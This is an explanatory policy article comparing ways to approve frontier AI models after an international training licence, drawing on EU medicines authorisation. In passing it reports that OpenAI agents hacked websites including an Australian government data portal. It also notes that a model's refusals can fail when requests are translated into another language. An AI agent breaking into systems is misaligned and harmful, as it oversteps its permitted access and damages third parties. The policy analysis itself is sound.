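# After an International Training Licence: One Deployment Approval for All States, or National Approval in Each

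## The question and the terms it uses

A training licence is permission from an international body to carry out a large AI training run. The body would grant it after reviewing the developer's plan and safeguards. No such body exists, though several published proposals would create one. Licensing a training run leaves open who decides whether people in a given country may use the resulting model. The international body could decide for all member states at once, or each state could decide for itself. Governments already use several arrangements between these two for medicines and aircraft.

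Suppose thirty states have signed a treaty and set up the body. A developer submits its plan, the body licenses the training run, and some months later the developer wants to offer the finished model to the public in all thirty states. Whose permission does it need?

The training licence alone does not settle who approves a model's release, because it only permits training. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, each of the thirty states keeps control over its own market, and the developer has to satisfy thirty sets of national rules, some strict and some minimal. The treaty's drafters could change that in two ways. They could let the training licence also permit release, with no further decision. Or they could have the body take a second decision, on the finished model, that binds all thirty states. Both designs give one approval for all states, but the first grants it before the model exists.

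### Frontier models and how they reach users

The largest training runs produce frontier models, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) defines as general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable models in use. Which models qualify therefore changes as the technology does. Legislators need a fixed threshold, and they have based it on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 operations in EU law and 10^26 in California and New York, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU threshold but below the other two. Thirty states would have to agree on which training runs need a licence before they could issue one.

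A training run starts with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Computers in a data centre feed it text and other data, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights to reduce that error slightly. They repeat this for weeks or months over enormous quantities of data. Developers then usually train the model further, rewarding it for good answers and completed tasks and teaching it to refuse some requests. The result is a file of weights. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they learn much of what it can do by testing it partway through the run and again at the end.

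Deployment means making the trained model available for use. A developer may deploy the model only inside its own company, for use by staff and automated agents. It may run the model on servers it controls and sell access online, which lets it log users' requests, block some of them, change the model overnight or deny access to a whole country. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies.

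Market entry, a narrower idea, is the point at which a developer may lawfully offer a model to users in a particular state. A government can set conditions on the entry of an online service, and the developer can comply with them. Published weights are available in every country from the day of publication, whatever any one government has decided. A model used only internally never enters a market, though it may still affect people abroad. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has acknowledged that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks online largely on their own) hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. A rule on what companies may offer to Australian users does not cover an agent that someone runs from another country.

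Not all governments regard published weights as a danger. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts running or adapting openly available models among the ways a country can gain AI capacity, and that the panel ties this to "sovereign AI". If a country cannot afford a frontier model of its own, an international decision against publishing a model's weights could deny it the version it most wanted.

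### From one decision to thirty

A receiving state is one asked to accept an approval given by another state or an international body. The legal forms range on a single scale by how much that state may still decide, from having no say to making a fresh decision.

A single authorisation is one decision that allows a product on the market in every member state at once. The developer in the example files one application and gets one answer. A government that dislikes the answer may have argued against it inside the international body, but it cannot decide separately whether to allow the product on its own market.

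Under mutual recognition, states go on issuing their own approvals and have a duty to accept each other's. One state examines the model and approves it, and the other twenty-nine must accept that approval unless a ground for refusal on an agreed list applies. This only works if each government presumes that the others examine products about as carefully as it would itself. (Trade negotiators also use the phrase for agreements to accept each other's test results or certificates, which can leave the approval of the product with the receiving state.)

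Under validation, the receiving state decides whether to grant its own approval. The procedure is usually shorter than a full examination because officials build on the findings of the authority that first certified the product. Reliance is looser. An authority uses another's assessment to make its own decision but has no duty to agree with it, so two governments could rely on the same test report and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

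Without reliance, the receiving state ignores what others have found and examines the model from scratch, so thirty states conduct thirty examinations. Many states could not do this today, and the right to do it is of little use to a government without examiners. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in November that many countries lack the capacity to test models that others have developed.

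How much control a state has in practice depends on more than its form of approval's place on the scale, because drafters can add a safeguard clause. This clause lets a state refuse or suspend a product that others have approved, on stated grounds and usually for a limited time. A state under a single authorisation with a generous safeguard clause may have more control than a state whose officials validate whatever arrives. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants something stronger than the usual clause. At a UN summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, an interviewer asked her whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier developer's models in an emergency. She said yes, and that the ability to end the purchase had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

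All of these forms concern permission to enter a market, and none guarantees supply. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two models from the American developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic suspended access altogether, then restored it less than two weeks later to more than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, as Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* describes. An approval valid in thirty states would not have helped foreign customers that month. The developer's home state can also block supply, and a treaty on market entry would not remove that power unless the home state had signed it and it also covered exports.

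### What exists in late 2026

No international licence exists for training or deploying a model. Developers are subject to national law, and to EU law in the EU, and the requirements vary widely. Internationally, Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes a patchwork of standards, resolutions, principles, summits and one framework convention, each of which is narrow in scope, closed to many states, without means of enforcement, or some combination of these. Autumn 2026 has added several calls and pledges.

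The most widely backed proposal is the Call for Control, which Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched on 21 September with 22 signatories. The President of the Republic of Finland published the full text as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders want companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

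That last request comes closest to the body in the example, but the powers it covers (setting standards, verifying and convening), though useful, do not include licensing a training run or approving a release. Nor did the leaders say who would make the testing mandatory or what should happen when a model fails. The Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were all missing from the list on 22 September. By Gill's count, the list had grown to 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November.

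The Paris call differs in that companies signed it too. According to dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants by video on 9 November, with no EU officials on the list, and Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed first. Ten AI companies joined them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to the Canadian news site BetaKit.

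ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the signatories promised. Developers agreed to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, to let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments agreed to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. Together they agreed to build a common evaluation framework and to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository in a standard format.

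That repository could matter for entry, since reliance needs assessments that a foreign authority can read and compare. But the communiqué sets no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same article reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who took part in the meeting, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

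In a video message to the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, Macron went further and argued that agreement to the Paris principles should be a condition of access to markets. By then he counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. If governments adopted his proposal, a voluntary pledge would become a requirement for market entry, but each government would apply it separately unless they also agreed to recognise each other's decisions.

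At the Bridgetown summit, which Barbados and the UN hosted together, UN secretary-general António Guterres also asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had described the plan three days earlier: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". States would use the framework to build up their own safety infrastructure. Guterres spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, without a one-size-fits-all model, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. This is reliance on the scale above, because states would share evidence but each would make its own decision. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*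 found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

The United States and China separately agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly matching words from both sides. In early November, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would not commit either country to accept the other's test results.

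When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged joint work to prevent risks and keep AI under human control. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, and that details of the incident channel were still to come. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, had told reporters that anything like an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

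So the thirty states in the example may well have to proceed without the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Their body then could not compel an American developer to apply for a training licence. It could only make the licence a condition of selling in the thirty markets, so enforcing the licence against that developer would depend on control over market entry.

### Why medicines and aircraft

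Medicines and aircraft are the usual comparisons because they share three features with frontier models as the licensing proposals would treat them. A maker's mistake can kill people, the products are sold worldwide, and an authority must approve them before sale. Few other goods share all three features. Nuclear power stations are dangerous and need a licence, but each stands in one country under one regulator. Toys are sold worldwide, but in most places they don't need prior approval. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have spent decades deciding how far one country should rely on another's approval, and have sometimes found that an approval was less reliable than they had assumed.

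The comparison with medicines and aircraft is imperfect in some respects. A state can stop a box of tablets at the border or keep an airliner out of its airspace, but it has no comparable control over a file that people have already downloaded. A drug or an aircraft design also stays roughly as the authority approved it, whereas the developer of an online model can change it at any time. Timing differs too, because the approvals that states share in these fields concern a finished product. In medicines law, the closest equivalent to a training licence is permission to run a clinical trial, which regulators do not treat as permission to sell the drug.

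## What a training review can settle about later deployment

Suppose the international body grants the training licence in January and the developer finishes training in June. In January the reviewers have a detailed file on the developer's plan but no model to test. Whether the body could approve release in all thirty states based on that file depends on which facts reviewers can have that early, and on whether the facts they get later mean the same thing in every state.

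### What reviewers know in January and what they learn in June

*Certified Safe* (2024) has the most detailed list of what a developer would submit before training. It proposes a US licensing scheme that borrows from how the country's regulators certify aircraft designs. The application has five parts. The developer describes the model's architecture, training data and intended deployment setting. It states how many operations each stage of training will use. It shows that the data centres can keep out attackers of a given strength. It commits to safety measures during the run, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected. Finally, it predicts the model's scores on standard tests at a series of checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), with a tolerance range for each prediction.

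Inspectors can check most of this before training starts, by visiting the data centre and auditing the security and safety measures. In January, though, nobody can check the predicted scores themselves, only the reasoning behind them. Developers reason from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's average error from its compute and data. Average error tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities may not follow it. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed to language models that improved quite suddenly with size at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The paper acknowledges that some researchers dispute these jumps, but it still concluded that nobody had a rigorous way to determine, before training, whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities. A year later, *Certified Safe* argued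 more narrowly that newer techniques can turn a predicted error into predicted abilities, but may miss an ability that appears abruptly.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating by capability and risk would be more direct, but governments use compute thresholds because compute is a proxy available before training.

The January licence can record that the data centre is secure, the plan is sound and the forecast is plausible. Reviewers can't know until June what the model can do, how it behaves under test, or how well its refusals hold up against skilled people trying to get round them.

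Drafters could write a conditional permission into the training licence, allowing the developer to release the model if it scores below a stated level on listed tests. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a similar approach when it argues that approval regulation would have developers make a safety case for release (a structured argument that release is acceptably safe) before development begins. But somebody would still have to run the tests in June and decide whether the model meets the condition, which is effectively a second decision. If the developer runs them unsupervised, the thirty states have in effect let it approve its own model.

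The condition would also be hard to write in time. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator and the developer draw up the release requirements while the model trains, partly so that they can add to the list when a checkpoint shows something new. If evaluators find that the model will be able to browse the internet on its own, they might add a requirement that it respect the files in which website owners tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Aviation regulators have decades of practice and a long code of standard rules, but they still added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. A body that fixed its release conditions before training would have to foresee all such requirements.

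Reviewers can test checkpoints during training, so the line between January and June is less sharp than the example suggests. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator could halt a run that far exceeded its forecast, for example if the model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training. A training licence with inspection rights would therefore provide some of the evidence for a release decision months early, though that evidence would be about an unfinished model, usually one without its final refusal training.

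People continue to discover what a model can do, and how it can fail, after its training review. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step could make it perform much better. Years after the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, one user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) thought many models would probably show unknown capabilities and weaknesses after passing a thorough evaluation, and therefore suggested that licences require monitoring after deployment.

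### Findings that travel and findings that are local

A finding holds in all thirty states if a competent examiner in any of them would get the same result from the same model, and the result would matter there for the same reasons. It is local if it depends on something about the state, such as its languages, its laws or the condition of its hospitals. The table shows which of the main findings hold in all thirty states and which are local.

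| Finding | When reviewers can have it | Does it travel? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | Planned figure before training, actual figure after | Yes |
| Contents of the training data | Before training | Yes, though whether the data is lawful varies |
| Security of the weights | Before training, with checks afterwards | Yes |
| Ability to help make biological weapons | Forecast before training, measurement after | Largely |
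| Ability to break into computer systems | Forecast before training, measurement after | The ability does, the likely damage does not |
| Strength of refusals | After training | Depends on whom the refusal protects |
| Quality and bias of answers in a local language | After training | No |
| Conformity with local law | Mostly after training | No |
| Exposure of hospitals, elections and networks | At any time, without the model | No |

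Weight security is the clearest example of a training review finding that is useful in every country. A thief who copies the weights from a data centre in one country can run them in any other, so all thirty governments want the same protections at the same site. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights researchers could apply to use, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and reports that in 2024 no company reached level three, the level that would probably stop criminal syndicates or insiders. Thirty governments inspecting the same data centre separately would learn little more than one good team could tell them.

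Dangerous biological capability is nearly as simple, because the same weights give a non-expert the same help in designing a pathogen in every state. But Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it raises the risk well above what people could do without it, and that assessors should allow for society's defences. These defences vary by state. For example, a state where every company that makes DNA to order screens for dangerous sequences is safer than one where none do. Pathogens cross borders, however, so a state with good screening is still exposed to pathogens made elsewhere, and the risk is for practical purposes shared.

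Other harms depend much more on where the user is. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of copywriting, which is useful when a company drafts internal messages but harmful when propagandists use it to spread disinformation. The harm may depend almost entirely on circumstances the developer cannot see while building the model. A government three weeks from an election has reason to worry about persuasive political text when its neighbours may not, and its electoral law may forbid text that theirs allows.

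Bias scores are also local, though less obviously. *Certified Safe* suggests that a model for wide public release might have to keep its rate of harmful answers low on BBQ, a hand-built set of questions that tests for social bias. A good score is evidence about the groups the questions cover, so it gives a country with different minorities no assurance about those minorities, however carefully the examiners ran the test.

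The table shows that most of what reviewers can establish before training applies in every state. All thirty states could therefore accept a training licence for what it covers without giving up much. Findings about dangerous capability give the strongest reason for a common decision on release, but they come too late for the training licence to include them.

### Three hard cases

A safeguard that fails in one language can be a local problem or a problem for every state, depending on whether it protects the user or other people. A model might refuse in English to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen but explain it when asked in Amharic. Anyone in Norway or Brazil can put the question through a translation program, so the failure affects all thirty states, not just Ethiopia. If the model instead refuses in English to coach a teenager in hiding an eating disorder but gives that coaching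 in Amharic, the harm falls mostly on people who speak Amharic, and the finding is largely local.

Examiners who work in English could clear the model in good faith, whereas an Ethiopian authority would probably find the failure quickly. So a single state may be the only one able to make a finding that holds in all thirty. A sudden improvement like the one in Farsi can also make old tests unreliable. A model's predecessor may have answered so poorly in a language that its refusals there hardly mattered, so testing it in that language is no guide to a successor that answers fluently.

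A training review can establish what a model is able to do, but the risk from that ability varies between states. Suppose examiners find that a model can exploit a known flaw in an outdated operating system. That finding holds everywhere, but if 2% of hospitals in one state still run the system and 40% do in another, the share of hospitals exposed is twenty times as high in the second. Anderljung and colleagues note that AI that finds software flaws could end up helping defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders find and patch the flaws faster than attackers exploit them. A hospital with no budget for new software cannot meet that condition.

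Refusing market entry would not stop an attacker abroad from using the model against the exposed state's hospitals, so that state would gain more from having its exposure count in a common decision than from deciding for itself. But a common decision raises a distributional problem. If the body sets its safeguards for the most exposed member, one country's neglected equipment determines what users in the other twenty-nine can have. If it sets them for the average member, the exposed state carries a risk that its partners have accepted on its behalf. Better testing would not resolve this, because the states already agree about what the model can do.

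In the third case, the developer keeps the model's weights the same after review but changes what surrounds them, for example by connecting the model to a search engine or rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every user's request). Anderljung and colleagues compare the model to a carpenter whose abilities depend on the tools available. They cite early research in which a model with a few simple tools, such as a calculator and a search engine, and a small number of examples did much better than the same model unaided. So a capability finding can be correct in all thirty states in June and out of date in all of them by September.

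The proposals deal with this by testing again. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a lighter risk assessment every three months or so, and another before any large update. If thirty states each did the quarterly check, a developer would face 120 assessments a year for one model, against four for a shared check. *Certified Safe* would have developers notify the regulator before retraining a released model to fix a safety problem, and would repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. It also calls for periodic tests with the newest techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its licence, however, covers the model but not the applications that others build on it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a separate licence for those applications, with automatic approval where they bring no significant gain in capability.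 Somebody must first establish that there was no significant gain, which is difficult when the gain comes from a new tool.

Such changes can also be local. A developer can give the same model one system prompt in France and another in Kenya, perhaps to comply with each country's law, and a Kenyan bank can connect it to a payment system that exists nowhere else. The thirty governments would then share one set of weights but have up to thirty different products in use. Each could rely on another's findings about the weights, but often not on its findings about a particular product.

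### What the proposed licences would authorise

All the proposals here set further conditions on releasing a model after its training has been permitted, but they divide the two permissions in different ways. The oldest, written by Anderljung and colleagues in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. No model deployed at the time appeared to them to have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety, and they thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the day. The 24 contributors, some of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, which a developer would obtain and keep by meeting safety standards. They compared it to the approval of medicines for sale.

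One proposal includes a development licence as a possible complement to a licence for wide deployment. The development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. It would apply this early because thieves can take a model before release, developers test and use models internally well before the public sees them, and a company may never release some models, using them instead to create products that it sells. In the last two cases, a licence for wide deployment would come too late or never apply, so the development licence would be the only control.

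*Certified Safe*, an older proposal, divides the process into five phases and requires the regulator's approval to move from one to the next. In the first, Ideation, the developer reports the compute it intends to use, and most models below 10^26 operations are exempt from the later phases. The second, Before Training, ends with a Training Authorization, which permits only the training run, on the agreed terms. In the third, During Training, the developer and regulator write the release requirements and a plan for testing them. In the fourth, Compliance Showing and Finding, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator, which has full access to the model, repeats some of them. A model that passes receives a deployment card listing the permitted conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. The fifth, Post-Deployment, lasts as long as the model is in service. Internal use also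 needs approval, but the proposal lists secret internal deployment among the problems that most need further work, since a firm could copy a model for its own engineers the day training ends.

Belfield, writing in September 2024, uses fewer stages. Developers would notify the government of a planned run, and later might need a risk assessment or approval before starting. After training, under what he calls release gate regulation, the regulator could authorise deployment on the basis of independent tests. If the results were unsatisfactory, it could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data.

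In January 2024, Smith set out three options without choosing one. The government could require a single licence before development, with duties that continue through to deployment. It could instead require separate licences for hardware, training and release, so that Microsoft would need one for its data centre and OpenAI would need two more, one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Or it could license only deployment and review how the developer had trained the model. The weakness of this last option, Smith points out, is that a rival state could steal the model from a badly secured data centre during training.

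More recently, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* has separated the approvals for training, for release of the weights and for access through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. This fits the way developers release models better than one general deployment licence does, because a regulator can withdraw approval for API access but cannot undo the publication of weights.

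ControlAI's brief (2024 or later) proposes a training licence for runs above 10^25 operations, a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers capable of more than 10^17 operations per second, and an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model. None of these authorises the release of the original model. The regulator would control release through prohibitions, including a ban on deploying any system for which nobody can make a robust safety argument. Of all these designs, this comes closest to letting a training licence cover release, and it relies on the regulator to intervene afterwards if the model breaks a prohibition.

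The proposals offer very little on how states would recognise each other's approvals. ControlAI wants a regulator in each country but gives no rule for a model licensed in one country that a developer wants to offer in another. Smith deals only with the United States. *Certified Safe* assigns every approval to a single US federal agency, and none of its five phases has a step for a foreign regulator's decision. It does argue that a regulator with power to recall models would probably not work at the level of individual US states, but that argument supports a single authority for the US market and doesn't address other countries' markets. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* likewise takes the US agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power as its models.

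In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues mention an international standards body or trade agreements for AI products that meet safety standards. They also suggest that a jurisdiction could regulate the models people there may use, so that companies gain nothing by moving abroad. Each state would then control entry to its own market, with no duty to accept another state's approval.

Belfield has the most developed international plan. An International AI Agency would write common standards and monitor compliance with them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. He contrasts this with a scheme that would certify states instead of inspecting companies and their data centres. He argues that his plan would spare companies from supplying "slightly different information in a dozen different ways". But national regulators would still decide whether to allow a release,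 and his plan does not require them to accept a foreign decision.

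## One authorisation for every state: the EU's centralised medicines procedure

The AI licensing proposals barely discuss how one state should treat another's approval, but the European Union has used a single authorisation procedure, called the centralised procedure, for many new medicines since 1995. A company files one application and the EU takes one decision. If the EU approves the medicine, the company may sell it in all 27 member states and in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. That makes thirty countries, the same number as in the example.

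### From application to decision

A company with a new cancer drug has to use the centralised procedure, which means applying to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), an EU body based in Amsterdam. EMA's 2015 leaflet *Applying for EU marketing authorisation* gives the order of steps. Between 18 and 7 months before applying, the company asks EMA to confirm that the drug is eligible. About seven months before, it announces its plans, and EMA's expert committee appoints rapporteurs, the members who will lead the assessment.

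National medicines agencies supply most of the people who assess the drug for the Agency, so a team from the Swedish agency and another from the Spanish one might examine the trial data on behalf of all thirty countries. Their reports go to the Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use, which has one member from each EU state, one each from Iceland and Norway, and a few co-opted specialists. A country with a small agency therefore gets an assessment it could not have produced alone, and still has an expert on the committee who can object to it.

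The committee has 210 days to reach an opinion. The clock stops while the company answers the committee's questions, so applications often take a year or more. Members try to reach a consensus. If they fail, the committee adopts the majority's position as its opinion and attaches the dissenters' reasons.

A favourable opinion also sets the terms of use. According to the European Commission's *Authorisation procedures*, the committee attaches a draft summary of the product's characteristics, which tells doctors who should take the drug and at what dose, along with the patient leaflet and the packaging text. The same terms then apply in all thirty countries, much as the deployment card in *Certified Safe* would fix a model's permitted uses.

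Within 15 days the Agency sends its opinion to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has another 15 days to send a draft decision to a standing committee of officials from the member states. They have 15 days to comment on the translation into their own language and 22 days on the substance. The Commission should adopt a binding decision within 67 days of the opinion. If the clock never stopped, the procedure would take at most 277 days from application to decision. The authorisation initially lasts five years.

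In 2025 the Agency recommended 104 medicines for human use, 38 of them with an active substance new to the EU, according to ESWI's *European Medicines Agency EMA 2025 annual report*, a summary by a European group of influenza researchers. An international AI body would probably receive far fewer applications, but it would have to reassess each model more often because developers keep changing their models after release.

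### Why the Agency advises and the Commission decides

The Agency does nearly all the work but cannot take the decision. EMA's *Authorisation of medicines* states that the Agency has "no authority to actually permit marketing". The reason goes back to 1958, when the Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the Italian steel company Meroni, that the European institutions could not give wide discretionary powers to bodies that the treaties had not created. Later judgments have relaxed the rule, and the EU's aviation agency issues aircraft certificates itself, but assessment and decision remain separate for medicines.

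This year's reform slightly changes the division of work between the Agency and the Commission. According to Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), a law firm's guide to the reform, the Agency will in principle decide whether a product in development qualifies as an orphan medicine, meaning a treatment for a rare disease. Until now the Commission has decided this on the Agency's advice. The designation brings commercial incentives but does not authorise the product for sale.

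The *Meroni* rule binds only the EU, so a treaty on AI could give its expert body whatever powers the drafters liked. The EU's division between expert advice and political decision might still be worth copying. Whether a drug shrinks tumours is a scientific question, but how much risk the public should bear for a benefit is partly a political one, and in the EU the final decision is made by the Commission, which answers to governments and an elected parliament. The case of the hospitals with outdated computers also raised the question of how much risk is acceptable, which no test of the model could settle. The Commission nearly always follows the Agency's advice on medicines and has to give detailed reasons if it departs from it. The political stage therefore rarely changes the result, but it does establish who is responsible for it.

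The Agency also has trouble finding independent experts. The Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text of February, acknowledges that there are few experts on rare diseases and highly innovative technologies, and that many of them take part in the research. It lets the Agency hear an expert with a conflict of interest before completing an assessment, but excludes that expert from the deliberations and the decision. Frontier AI would need a similar rule, and need it more often, because so many of the people who understand the largest models work for the companies that make them.

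### What an outvoted state can do

If the Danish member of the committee thinks a new drug is unsafe and loses the vote, Denmark itself has not yet been outvoted. Committee members sit as experts, and governments may not give them instructions that conflict with that task. The company may ask the committee to re-examine an opinion that goes against it, but a government has no such right.

The Danish government can comment on the draft decision when it reaches the standing committee. If its comments raise an important scientific question that the Agency has not addressed, the Commission has to suspend the procedure and send the application back to the Agency. Otherwise the states vote by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of them, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither Denmark alone nor a handful of small states together could block the drug.

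After that, Denmark has about two months to ask the EU courts to annul the decision. Judges will look for procedural faults and obvious errors, but they won't reassess the trial data. Once the drug is on sale, Denmark can also ask for a safety review, which EMA calls a referral. Any member state may request one if it has doubts about a drug's safety or its balance of benefit and risk. A referral can end with new warnings, restrictions or suspension across the whole EU. But Denmark cannot keep the drug off its own market just because it still disagrees with the decision.

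Norway and Iceland have less influence than Denmark. Each has a member on the expert committee, but the standing committee consists only of EU states, so the two governments accept decisions they cannot vote on. Liechtenstein has no member on either committee. All three have judged that access to the system is worth this. An AI treaty might well attract countries in the same position, which would gain much from a shared assessment but have too little influence to demand a say in the decision.

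### Which medicines take the central route

The centralised procedure has always been compulsory for only some medicines. The 2004 regulation requires it for biotechnology products, orphan medicines, and new active substances against AIDS, cancer, diabetes and neurodegenerative disorders. The EMA leaflet also lists advanced therapies (treatments based on genes, cells or tissues) and new substances for viral and autoimmune diseases. A company may choose the procedure for any other new active substance, for a significant innovation, or where a single authorisation would benefit patients.

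National authorities still authorise most generic drugs and non-prescription medicines. To sell one of these in several countries, a company can use the mutual recognition procedure or the decentralised procedure, both of which rely on cooperation between the national authorities.

The new regulation requires centralised approval for new medicines and for those that will serve the whole EU population, with the aim of a high standard of scientific evaluation. For other products, companies may choose the centralised procedure where a single approval brings added value for patients. National authorities may approve generics, which are copies of drugs whose legal protection has run out, even if the original had a central authorisation. Regulators have already evaluated the substance, and national approval is expected to make cheap versions widely available.

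Frontier models would fall on the central side of this line, since they are new and a developer can offer them to everyone at once. An adapted version, such as a licensed model that a Kenyan bank connects to its payment system, looks more like a generic and could be left to national authorities. But a generic must match the original closely, while people usually adapt a model to make it do something the original did not.

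### What the 2026 reform changes

The EU has just rewritten these rules, but most of the new law does not apply yet. According to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, the Commission proposed the reform in April 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 11 December 2025. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 28 September 2026, and the Parliament gave final approval on 25 November.

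Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports that the EU's pharmaceutical reform appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and enters into force on 23 December 2026. Most provisions apply only from December 2028. Until then, companies and regulators keep using the old rules, with some exceptions, including an incentive for new antibiotics and part of the rules on shortages.

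The main change to the centralised procedure is its scope. In the compromise text, the procedure is compulsory for any medicine with a new active substance, whatever disease it treats, as well as for medicines for children that use a special paediatric authorisation and priority antimicrobials (drugs against resistant infections). After some thirty years of experience, the governments have chosen to send more products through the single procedure, which is decent evidence that the states find it tolerable. However, they reached that view inside a union that already had a common court and a common market, and thirty states linked only by an AI treaty would have much less to build on.

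The Agency will also have 180 days for scientific evaluation instead of 210, and the number of its committees for human medicines will fall from five to two: the main expert committee and the one that monitors side effects.

### What each state keeps

A central authorisation permits a medicine to be sold, but it does not oblige a health service to pay for it. Pricing and reimbursement remain national or regional decisions, and EMA has no part in them. Most patients cannot pay for a new cancer drug themselves, so a government that declines to reimburse it in practice keeps it from nearly everyone without breaking EU law. A government can refuse reimbursement, or bargain hard over the price, without claiming that EMA got the science wrong.

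States have also kept an exception on moral grounds. Article 4 of the 2001 medicines directive does not affect national laws that prohibit or restrict the sale of medicines as contraceptives or abortifacients, and the 2004 regulation applies the same exception to central authorisations. In January 2015, for example, the Commission allowed pharmacies to sell the emergency contraceptive ellaOne without a prescription, but Poland restored the requirement in 2017. A similar exception covers products made from particular kinds of human or animal cells, such as embryonic stem cells.

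The drafters named the contested subjects in advance and left them to national law. A state that objects to contraceptives on moral grounds therefore doesn't have to argue that they are unsafe, which keeps the moral disagreement out of the scientific assessment. An AI treaty could do the same for political advertising or sexual content, where testing the model won't settle the differences between states. The medicines list is short, though, and governments would probably want a much longer one for a technology that can discuss any subject.

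The third reserved power is a safeguard clause for emergencies. Under Article 20 of the 2004 regulation, a state may suspend the use of a centrally authorised medicine on its territory when urgent action is essential to protect human health or the environment. It must give the Commission and the Agency its reasons by the next working day, and the Commission must immediately start an EU-wide review. The suspension may last until the Commission makes a final decision. This power is much narrower than the "kill switch" that Mia Mottley wants for Barbados, because the state must claim urgency and the Commission makes the final decision.

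In practice governments have found other ways to act. In March 2021 Denmark stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine against Covid-19 after reports of rare blood clots, and Germany, France, Italy and others soon paused it too. The Agency concluded on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks. Most of these countries resumed, several with age limits, while Denmark dropped the vaccine from its programme in April. The vaccine's EU authorisation remained valid throughout. Governments could do this easily because they bought the doses and ran the clinics, and they will seldom have that kind of control over an AI service that citizens reach through a browser.

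### Authorised everywhere, available in some places

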